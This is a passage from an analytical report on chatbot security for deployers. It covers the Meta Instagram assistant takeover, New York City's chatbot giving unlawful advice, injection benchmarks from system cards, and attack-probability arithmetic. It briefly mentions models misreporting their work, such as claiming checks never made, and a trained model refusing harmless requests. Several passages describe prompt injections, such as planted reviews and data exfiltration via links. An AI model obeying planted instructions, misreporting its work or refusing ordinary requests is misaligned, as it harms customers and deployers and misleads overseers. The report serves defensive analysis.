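| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues express the second row as 71% acceptance, which makes acceptance seem more common than it is. There were only ten acceptances among 264 companies, although a company that doesn't mention prompt injection might still accept a report of it.

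The companies' reasons for excluding reports mostly make sense to a security team. Eight companies said the problem had no demonstrable impact, seven called it expected behaviour, and five said it couldn't be reproduced reliably. A team that fixes flaws one at a time can't do much with a single false answer. But the person who noticed it then needs somewhere else to report it, and only a few companies, such as Google, have a separate channel for such problems.

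Teams can also accept a report and decide not to act. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) write in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that most security teams would treat one way of misusing a chatbot as "informative", meaning it doesn't need immediate attention. Google's Chrome programme closed their report of another problem as "Won't Fix". They don't give Google's reasons, so it is hard to judge whether the decision was wrong. They also write for Intigriti, which runs bug bounties and gains when firms take more reports seriously.

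### Warnings addressed to everyone

A firm that nobody contacts directly has to learn from general warnings. OWASP's list of the main risks names types of weakness that developers can look for, but a shop can't learn from it whether its own chatbot is exposed. Suppliers' advisories are more practical. Huang and colleagues cite one in which Microsoft's security centre recommends keeping untrusted text separate and using fixed rules to block the routes by which data could leave.

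The same advisory describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most common techniques in real incidents. That seems to conflict with OWASP's finding that few injections appear in incident records. Microsoft may be counting private reports that never reach a public database. If so, a manager who relies on public records will underestimate the risk.

The best-known public record is probably the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from journalists, researchers and users. Piao and colleagues found 1,130 incidents in it up to the end of 2024 and linked 320 of them to companies in their study. Most public incidents involved harmful or misleading content, while the companies' reporting policies concentrated on technical flaws. Someone planning a chatbot can use the database to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere. But no program compares its entries with a shop's system prompt, so the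 shop learns from it only if an employee reads it.

Few small firms are likely to do that. Asked where they had sought advice on cyber security in the past year, only 1% of businesses in DSIT's survey named the NCSC, whose 2023 post had warned about almost exactly the kind of attack that later worked on Bunq. External consultants or IT providers were named by 27%. Most respondents answered by telephone without a list to choose from, which lowers the figure for any particular organisation. Consultants may also read the NCSC's advice and pass it on, but this depends on their knowing about the chatbot and considering it part of their job.

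Government guidance reaches more firms than the 1% suggests. When interviewers read out the names of several campaigns and codes, 58% of businesses recognised at least one, up from 38% a year earlier, though some of the rise may come from two codes that DSIT added to the list. Of the businesses that recognised at least one, 38% (about 22% of all businesses) had changed their security as a result, and 46% had done nothing. The guidance covered cyber security in general, so the share that has acted on a warning about chatbots must be much smaller.

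News stories may work better. Several firms told DSIT's interviewers that reports of large attacks had made their directors ask questions, although others doubted that the interest led to anything. Professional bodies also pass on warnings, and those for accountants may reach small shops, which are more likely to have an accountant than a security team. In May 2026, for example, the accountants' institute ICAEW reported in *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) that several national bodies had jointly published guidance on AI agents.

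### Meta's support assistant

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had both expertise and a way to receive reports. Piao and colleagues had listed it among the nine companies that did most to encourage reports of AI flaws. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was giving all accounts on both services an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta said in the announcement that the system could "prevent an account takeover" by noticing suspicious changes, as quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026).

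Strangers soon used the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. They claimed to own an account and asked the assistant to use a different email address. Meta's system sent a password reset link to that address, and the strangers changed the password and locked the owner out.

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. When hackers first learned of the method is less clear. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, write that a group discovered it in May, but a photo caption in the same article gives March. If Meta's start date is right, May is too late. The method spread more widely on 31 May, when word of it reached several channels on the messaging app Telegram, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

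Meta said on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. More users reported the next day that they had lost their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). The fix may have been incomplete, but some owners may have been late to notice the loss, and people selling stolen accounts had a reason to exaggerate.

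Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, Meta counted people whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account a hacker had probably entered. The true number could be lower, because some of those resets may have come from the real owners. Isaac and Tan saw internal documents that listed about 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of them breached. Two-factor authentication may explain much of the difference, since the hackers said their method failed against accounts that used it.

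This was mainly a failure of authorisation, the check on whether someone is allowed to do what they ask. In its letter to Maine, Meta said that the support tool "worked properly" and that a bug had kept separate code from comparing the new email address with the one on the account. Meta has an interest in that explanation, but it fits the facts. Nobody had to hide instructions in a document or persuade the model to break its rules. An ordinary web form connected to the same code could have sent the same link, and a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not have helped.

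The missing check is one of the oldest in account security. A tester could have found the bug before launch by requesting a reset with an address that wasn't on the account. So it is hard to blame the breach on a lack of knowledge about AI. Meta chose to let the assistant start password resets, and either nobody ran that test or nobody acted on the result.

Meta also seems to have missed warnings from its own users. People who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they couldn't get their case to a human. If victims in April and May had the same trouble, Meta had made it harder to hear from the people most likely to notice the problem. Anyone who found the flaw could report it through Meta's bug bounty, but they also had a financial reason to exploit it instead. The hackers claimed that the account names they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

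Meta then disabled the recovery tool and removed the code that let the chatbot reset accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. It also began checking its other chatbots. But according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment with forgotten passwords. That may have been reasonable if the other products didn't use the faulty code. Meta also had a benefit to weigh against the risk, since it said its automated support had raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% the previous year.

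### New York City's business chatbot

New York City knew about its chatbot's failures for almost two years before taking it down. The city announced the chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners find out about city rules. On the same day, it promised to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools and protecting people from their risks, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). People were therefore using the chatbot before the framework existed.

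On 29 March 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

Officials already understood the danger in general terms. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel that month and said "That can't happen to government". A partner at Nuvalence, a company that worked on the tool, said at the same panel that the commissioner's team always asked how to "get to yes". He said they discussed concerns, but not as a reason to slow down.

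Mayor Eric Adams said on 2 April that he had passed the whole story to his team, which would fix the problems. The chatbot stayed online, and one of his advisers compared it to the early version of the map service MapQuest, which had improved with use. The city added a clearer warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, but when a reporter asked, the chatbot answered that they were suitable as professional business advice.

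The comparison with MapQuest is partly right, because real questions reveal faults that testers miss. But New York could have collected those questions while limiting what the chatbot answered. Los Angeles carefully selected the content its chatbots used and did not use a language model, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. New York later seemed to restrict the questions its chatbot would answer. Then, in March 2025, it expanded the chatbot from business rules to city services in general.

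The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable that summer. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August, or about 36 a day. Only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of them gave it a thumbs down. When the auditors asked the same question about business rubbish collection twice, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. Wrongly declining to answer wastes people's time but is less likely to get them fined than the faults reported in 2024.

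The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate and that negative ratings came to about 2.25% of all responses. The second figure counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure of 71% may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures accuracy. The office had calculated accuracy by dividing by the number of questions it had recorded instead of the number people had asked. The auditors' correction put accuracy for August between 84.8% and 92.7%, but it still relied on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

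By then the chatbot had been in "beta", or public testing, for two years, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to change that. The label warned users, but it also let the city avoid saying how good the chatbot had to be before it counted as finished.

New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would close the city's chatbot to save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested it as a possible saving after seeing the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, just over 22 months after the first report.

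The reporting that led to the chatbot's closure was therefore the same reporting Adams had given his team in 2024, but this time it reached Mamdani's staff. They had not launched the chatbot, didn't have to defend it, and were looking for things to cut. The closure is only weak evidence that the city had come to take false answers more seriously, because it might have kept a cheaper chatbot with the same faults.

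### Who can switch it off

A firm's response to a direct warning suggests why it hadn't fixed its chatbot. If it repairs the chatbot within days, it probably hadn't known about the flaw. If nobody replies, the warning may not have reached anyone responsible for the chatbot. If someone replies but the firm changes nothing, it has chosen, rightly or wrongly, to leave the flaw in place. Of the plugin developers whom Kaya and colleagues warned in October 2024, some repaired the flaw, some chose to keep it and some did not reply.

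Meta may not have known about its bug until 31 May, and it acted quickly once it did. Further general warnings would probably have made little difference. Meta needed somebody with the authority to delay the launch until the password reset had passed a basic test. New York's officials knew what was wrong within six months of announcing the chatbot, and they chose to continue.

New York also had a problem with who was responsible for the chatbot. The technology office used about 50 vendors for the MyCity portal, which included the chatbot. When auditors asked for a list of project managers and their duties, they received generic job descriptions that did not include long-term goals. The auditors recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It disagreed with the auditors' criticism of its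 management but accepted that it would benefit from more in-house technical staff and less reliance on consultants.

People in the office read weekly reports on the chatbot and could correct individual answers. It is much less clear that any of them could have closed it after the mayor had promised to make it the best in the world. A city that wants to be able to close its chatbot could decide before launch how many wrong answers on legal questions it will accept, and have someone outside the project count them.

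Few studies seem to examine how firms divide this work between the people who build a chatbot and the people who secure it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes hour-long interviews with five practitioners about how their teams find and fix failures in applications built on language models, including banking chatbots. It lists data scientists, software engineers, product managers and AI researchers, but no security staff. Five people are too few to show what is usual, but the list raises the possibility that the team responsible for a chatbot's mistakes is not the one that receives security warnings.

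DSIT's survey offers a rough substitute. It found that 31% of UK businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security. The share was 68% among large businesses and 20% in retail and wholesale. That board member may never hear that a chatbot gave a false answer about refunds, because it isn't a security breach. The problem might go to customer service, which can apologise but can't change the system prompt.

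In a small firm, a warning that arrives is more likely to reach someone with the authority to act on it. DSIT notes that the person responsible for cyber security in a small organisation is often one of its senior managers. A shop owner who hears that her chatbot is giving out addresses can switch it off that afternoon without asking anyone. But a journalist or security researcher is much less likely to warn her than to warn Meta or New York City.

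## Whether safer models relieve deployers

A shop owner could still get a safer chatbot, even if nobody warns her, when the company that trains the model makes it harder to hijack and less likely to guess. She wouldn't have to hear about the improvement, hire a developer or put anyone in charge of it, which are the steps where other fixes stall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the models behind a very large number of chatbots, so one good training run could protect more shops than years of advisories. These companies can also spread the cost over all their customers, and they see far more attacks than any single shop does.

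### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train a model to put higher-ranked instructions, such as a developer's, ahead of lower-ranked ones, such as a user's. In some training examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, between the developer's message and the user's. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once, so that it would follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted with the higher ones. In other examples, they added a lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with a higher one, and trained the model to answer as if the conflicting instruction weren't there. For example, if a shoe shop's chatbot retrieves a review that contains an order to recommend a rival, it should answer as it would have without that order.

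Both kinds are necessary. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore customers altogether, which would be secure and useless.

The researchers tried the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. By their measures, resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training examples included no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first OpenAI product to use the method. Ma and colleagues later found that even attacks that weren't adapted to that model often worked on it.

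Training of this kind needs a large supply of attacks, and people write them slowly. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as one reason for building a system that attacks its Gemini models automatically. OpenAI reports that in tests against GPT-5.1, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI now trains its models against such attacks while trying to preserve their ability to finish legitimate tasks.

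### Results for recent models

Providers publish a new model's test results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests by an outside company, Gray Swan, which used 1,810 indirect injections against the model. The attacks aimed to make an agent steal or destroy data, take over a system or make unauthorised payments while it wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks by April, so their makers can't have tailored them to Astra. The figure for Astra includes OpenAI's added safeguards.

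OpenAI's own tests gave much better scores. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so these scores may partly reflect training on similar attacks. Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

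Another test in the same document is more directly relevant to how much work a deployer can skip. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, gave them ambiguous instructions, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised payments. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. Sol produced unintended outcomes 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it, while Astra produced them 3.4% of the time without it and 3.0% with it.

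Astra without the policy therefore did better than Sol with it. A firm that had never written such a policy would have gained more by changing models than by writing one, which is good evidence that a better model can relieve deployers of some work. But even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised payments in 4.3% of the tests for them, so a shop would still want a payment limit in ordinary code. The policy also didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all.

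Anthropic's models are harder to rank. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections.

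Whether a newer model makes a firm safer depends on which model it replaces. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed the 319-page document, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. A firm moving from Opus 4.8 would have become safer on those tasks, while a firm moving from Mythos Preview would apparently have become less safe.

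Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November. Opus 5.5 came out in between, and it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card also notes one respect in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

A deployer can't easily use such figures to choose between providers. VentureBeat compared OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% attack success rate for one of Anthropic's models before safeguards. OpenAI's score is the share of known attacks that failed on one kind of task, while Anthropic's rate is the share of attacks that succeeded across 129 browser environments when the attacker adapted as it went. The provider that ran the harder test therefore looks worse. VentureBeat also found that Google had given no figure for Gemini 3. The chapter on adversarial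 robustness in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks that seek help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological harm, which is little help to a shop worried about its product reviews.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed their instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. A firm that tested its chatbot only by typing attacks into the chat would see only the lower failure rate.

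Less has been published about factual errors. OpenAI tested Astra on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at the fastest settings, which is encouraging because shops want quick replies. But the choice of conversations could exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. If the test contains only questions the first model got wrong, the second will get every one right, even though both are equally accurate overall. OpenAI doesn't specify how many of the flagged errors Sol made.

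OpenAI also tested models on a task that needed a web search when the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. A shop's chatbot is in a similar position when it looks for a returns policy and finds nothing, though a shop is unlikely to pay for the highest setting.

A newer model can also be less accurate. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Gemini 4 Carbon improved on Gemini 4 Argon in coding and office work but had a higher hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's prompt injection score also fell, from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. For some models, customers don't get a hallucination rate. Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, criticises Google for withholding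 the rate for a model it has built into Search and Gmail.

### What a low rate means when attackers try again

If an attack works 1% of the time, it fails 99% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows how quickly this grows. The rates for Sol and Astra are calculated from Gray Swan's results after 15 attempts, assuming every attempt was independent and equally likely to work.

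| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.59% (GPT-6 Astra) | 6% | 45% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 48 attempts on average to get past Sol and about 169 to get past Astra. A bored customer would probably give up before then, but a program could make that many attempts with little delay.

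Attempts are rarely independent in practice, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. In February 2026 Anthropic published results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, while it operated a computer through the screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reports. At that rate, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success within eight attempts and near certainty within 30. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

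The likely explanation is that some tasks were easy to attack and others very hard. Suppose attacks on half of a chatbot's tasks succeed 2% of the time and attacks on the other half never do. The average is 1%. If every task had that rate, 100 attempts on one task would have a 63% chance of at least one success, but here the chance on a randomly chosen task is 43%. An attacker who knows which tasks are weak will concentrate on those, which raises the chance to 87%. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so a firm can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of work applies to another.

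The formula gives too low a figure for an attacker who learns from his failures, as the program that Nasr and colleagues used against published defences did. He can also practise elsewhere, since anyone can open an account with a model provider, copy a popular plugin's template and try thousands of attacks on an imitation shop. The real shop's logs might then contain only the attempt that worked.

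If 1,000 customers ask about a pair of boots, the chatbot may read the same planted review 1,000 times. Because the wording doesn't change, a model that ignores the review once will probably ignore it nearly every time, and a review that works once will probably keep working. The 1,000 readings are therefore closer to one attempted attack than to 1,000.

Better models help more directly with hallucination than with prompt injection because nobody is searching for the questions they get wrong. If a chatbot answers 12,000 questions a year and its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, it gives 120 wrong answers instead of 240. But halving the success rate of a prompt injection only doubles the average number of attempts a persistent attacker needs.

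### Getting the better model into the chatbot

A safer new model doesn't help a chatbot that still runs on last year's. Providers commonly let customers choose an exact version of a model and stay on it, which programmers call pinning. A firm that pins its model avoids sudden changes in the chatbot's behavior but keeps the old model's weaknesses.

Firms have good reasons to stay on a fixed model version. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's guide to the new model, lists changes that can break a live application, including new rules for carrying the model's earlier reasoning through a conversation and different requirements for computer-use tools. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers instructions written for earlier models, refusals, and turns that end before the work is done. A firm that spent weeks adjusting its system prompt may have to adjust it again.

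New versions also come quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a date of December 2025 for Gemini 3 Flash, one of its faster models, and dates between May and September 2026 for versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, though some of these may be dates when the documents were updated. If a developer took two days at £400 a day to test and adjust the chatbot for each of these four later versions, keeping up would have cost a shop £3,200, which is more than many of the mitigations that a better model is supposed to replace. A sensible shop would skip some versions. It would then miss any security improvements in them, because providers bundle those improvements with other changes. By contrast, operators could install the fix for Heartbleed without changing how their websites worked.

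Firms that use a developer's hosted model eventually have to switch when the developer retires it. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. This pushes firms harder than plugin developers can, since an old plugin keeps working for years. But a model may not be retired for a long time. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, so a firm could have used it for 22 months while safer models were released and retired. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers never faces such a deadline.

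There is little public data on how long deployers keep old models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025 and found that 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider in the past year, 11% had changed providers, and 23% had done neither. The respondents build AI products for a living, so the share that did neither is probably higher among small businesses. A team could also have upgraded its main product while leaving an older chatbot on its original model.

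A platform vendor can test a new model, adjust its templates and move thousands of shops to it overnight. The owner of a WordPress site who chose a model from a menu in 2024 has no one to do this for her, and may not change models until the provider retires hers and her chatbot stops working. She may then choose a new model in a hurry or leave the chatbot broken, like those Kaya and colleagues found.

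A small shop may be able to afford a strong model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as lower than before. A question with 3,000 tokens of instructions and retrieved text and a 300-token reply would cost 3.6 cents, so 12,000 questions a year would cost $432, not counting reasoning tokens. A firm that gets 1,000 questions an hour would pay over $300,000 a year and would have good reason to choose a cheaper model. Its managers should then look up that model's results, since a provider's headline figures usually describe its strongest model. The cheaper model isn't always worse. In OpenAI's workplace tests without the confirmation policy, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra had fewer unintended outcomes than Sol.

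Even the right model needs software that keeps the message labels intact, which many of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested failed to do. A deployer's chatbot may also lack some of the provider's protections. OpenAI's own products include a standard prompt meant to stop the model from misrepresenting its work, for instance by reporting checks it never made. A shop that builds on the same model presumably has to write its own. But OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour to all external use of Astra with tools, and deployers don't have to switch that on.

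### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people whom attackers are especially likely to target, such as executives. It disables or restricts features that a hijacked model could use to send data out. For example, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it can't leak a secret by including it in the address of a page it requests from the attacker's site. OpenAI offered the setting first to organisations on its business and education plans, whose administrators choose who gets it.

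Unlike training, Lockdown Mode doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI evidently thinks some customers need this kind of limit even with a well-trained model. But the setting removes features people like, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. It also protects people who use ChatGPT, such as a bank's staff, but not the bank's customers when they use a chatbot the bank has built.

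A similar setting for shops could stop a chatbot from showing links to other sites or contacting any address that isn't on an approved list. Shops would lose little, since few want their chatbot to send customers elsewhere. The setting would therefore make a better default than ChatGPT's version, which people would notice at once.

### What happened with earlier defaults

Cross-site scripting, a web attack, resembles prompt injection through reviews. An attacker posts a comment that contains code, and other visitors' browsers run it as if it came from the website. The fix, called escaping, replaces the special characters in the comment so that browsers display the code instead of running it. Programmers originally had to remember to do this everywhere visitors' text appeared. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, began escaping text automatically in version 1.0 in 2008, and Ruby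 on Rails followed with version 3.0 in 2010. Programmers who used these versions had to take a deliberate step to leave text unprotected.

No one has a good count of how many websites automatic escaping protected. Cross-site scripting still ranked first in the 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. That ranking partly reflects how many such flaws people report, and it covers old programs, programs built without toolkits that escape automatically, and places where programmers had switched the protection off. Automatic escaping very likely prevented a great many flaws, but making it the default in new versions did not protect sites that stayed on old ones.

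Encrypted web connections have a better record. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates to the public in December 2015. Before that, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt let software obtain, install and renew certificates, so hosting companies could turn on encryption for every customer without asking them. The organisation reported in February 2020 that 81% of page loads worldwide were encrypted, up from 58% in June 2017. The unencrypted share therefore fell from 42% to 19%, a half-life of about 28 months.

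Free certificates only partly explain the spread of encryption. From July 2018, Google's Chrome browser labeled every unencrypted page "Not secure", which made owners who did nothing look bad to their customers. The figures also count page loads, many of which come from a few large sites. Still, small sites adopted the protection in very large numbers, though this took years even with a fix that was automatic, free and complete.

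Two-step login shows most clearly how much a default can matter. A Google engineer reported in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, although Google had offered it free for about seven years. In late 2021 Google switched it on for over 150 million people who hadn't asked for it. Google reported that attackers then broke into 50% fewer of those accounts. It started with people whose accounts already had a suitable backup, such as a phone number, so that few would lock themselves out.

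In the two clearest successes, a supplier did nearly all the work and the customer lost little or nothing. With encryption, customers and browsers could also see which sites lacked it, and that put pressure on the remaining owners. Chatbot protections vary in how closely they match this pattern:

| Protection | Can a supplier switch it on for everyone? | Does the customer lose anything? | Can an outsider check it? |
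|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the conversation on the server | Yes | Rarely | Yes, with a simple test |
| Labeling retrieved text as having no authority | Yes | Little | Partly |
| A low default limit on refunds | Yes, if the owner can raise it | Some convenience | No |
| Provider training against injection | Yes, for customers who use the new model | Work on the upgrade | Only with many attacks |
| Input filters | Yes | Some harmless questions | Only with many attacks |
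| Cutting off outside content and tools | Yes | Often the feature the firm wanted | Partly |

The first two are the most like certificates and could spread as quickly or faster, since a few plugin companies control them. Provider training can reach as many chatbots as a default setting would, but users can't see whether a chatbot has it. No browser could mark a shop's chatbot "Not secure" because it runs on an old model. The website could publish the model's name, but as the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon show, a higher version number doesn't guarantee a safer chatbot.

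A cautious start like Google's with two-step login would suit chatbots. A supplier can tell from the settings whether a firm's chatbot reads reviews or can issue refunds. It could turn on stricter protections first for firms whose chatbots can do either, and leave alone those whose chatbots only give opening hours.

### Safer models and wider access

Firms may respond to a safer model by trusting it with more. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by taking more risks, and that the extra accidents had cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat belt laws have mostly found a much smaller effect or none, which weakens the general argument. But firms may have less reason to hold back than drivers, who risk their own lives by speeding, because a firm that gives its chatbot access to customer records mostly risks other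 people's data.

It doesn't take much extra access to cancel out the benefit of a safer model. Suppose an attacker makes 15 attempts to get refunds from a shop's chatbot, and Gray Swan's figures apply. With Sol and a daily refund limit of £500, the shop can expect to lose 27% of £500, or £135. If it moves to Astra, which is more than three times as hard to hijack, but raises the limit to £2,000, its expected loss rises to 8.5% of £2,000, or £170.

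That could still be a good decision for the shop if the higher limit saves staff more than £35 worth of work for every such attack. The objection is stronger when the shop gets the convenience and customers bear the loss, as they would if the shop connected its order records to the chatbot because the model was safer.

OpenAI's products offer some evidence for the objection. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, the company added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on Astra-based agents "built to handle everything". An agent that works all day on someone's email and accounts reads far more text from strangers than a chatbot that answers one question, and it can do more damage. Bunq also plans to let its assistant move money.

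But neither example shows that better security caused the wider access. OpenAI and Bunq have commercial reasons to offer these features, and more capable models make them possible whether or not they resist attacks better. OpenAI also added its external monitoring when it released Astra, so it didn't rely on the model alone. If access would have grown anyway, a safer model reduces the harm from that access rather than causing it.

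No published study appears to have compared what firms let their chatbots do before and after changing models. Platform vendors could easily do this, since they know which model each customer uses, which tools it has connected, and when it changed either. If firms usually widen access soon after switching to a model advertised as safer, but not after other model changes, that would be real evidence that Peltzman's argument applies to chatbots. Until someone does this study, a firm can upgrade its model and keep the old limits for a few months. It then gets the full benefit of the upgrade, and some records of how the new model behaves with its own customers, before deciding whether to loosen the limits.
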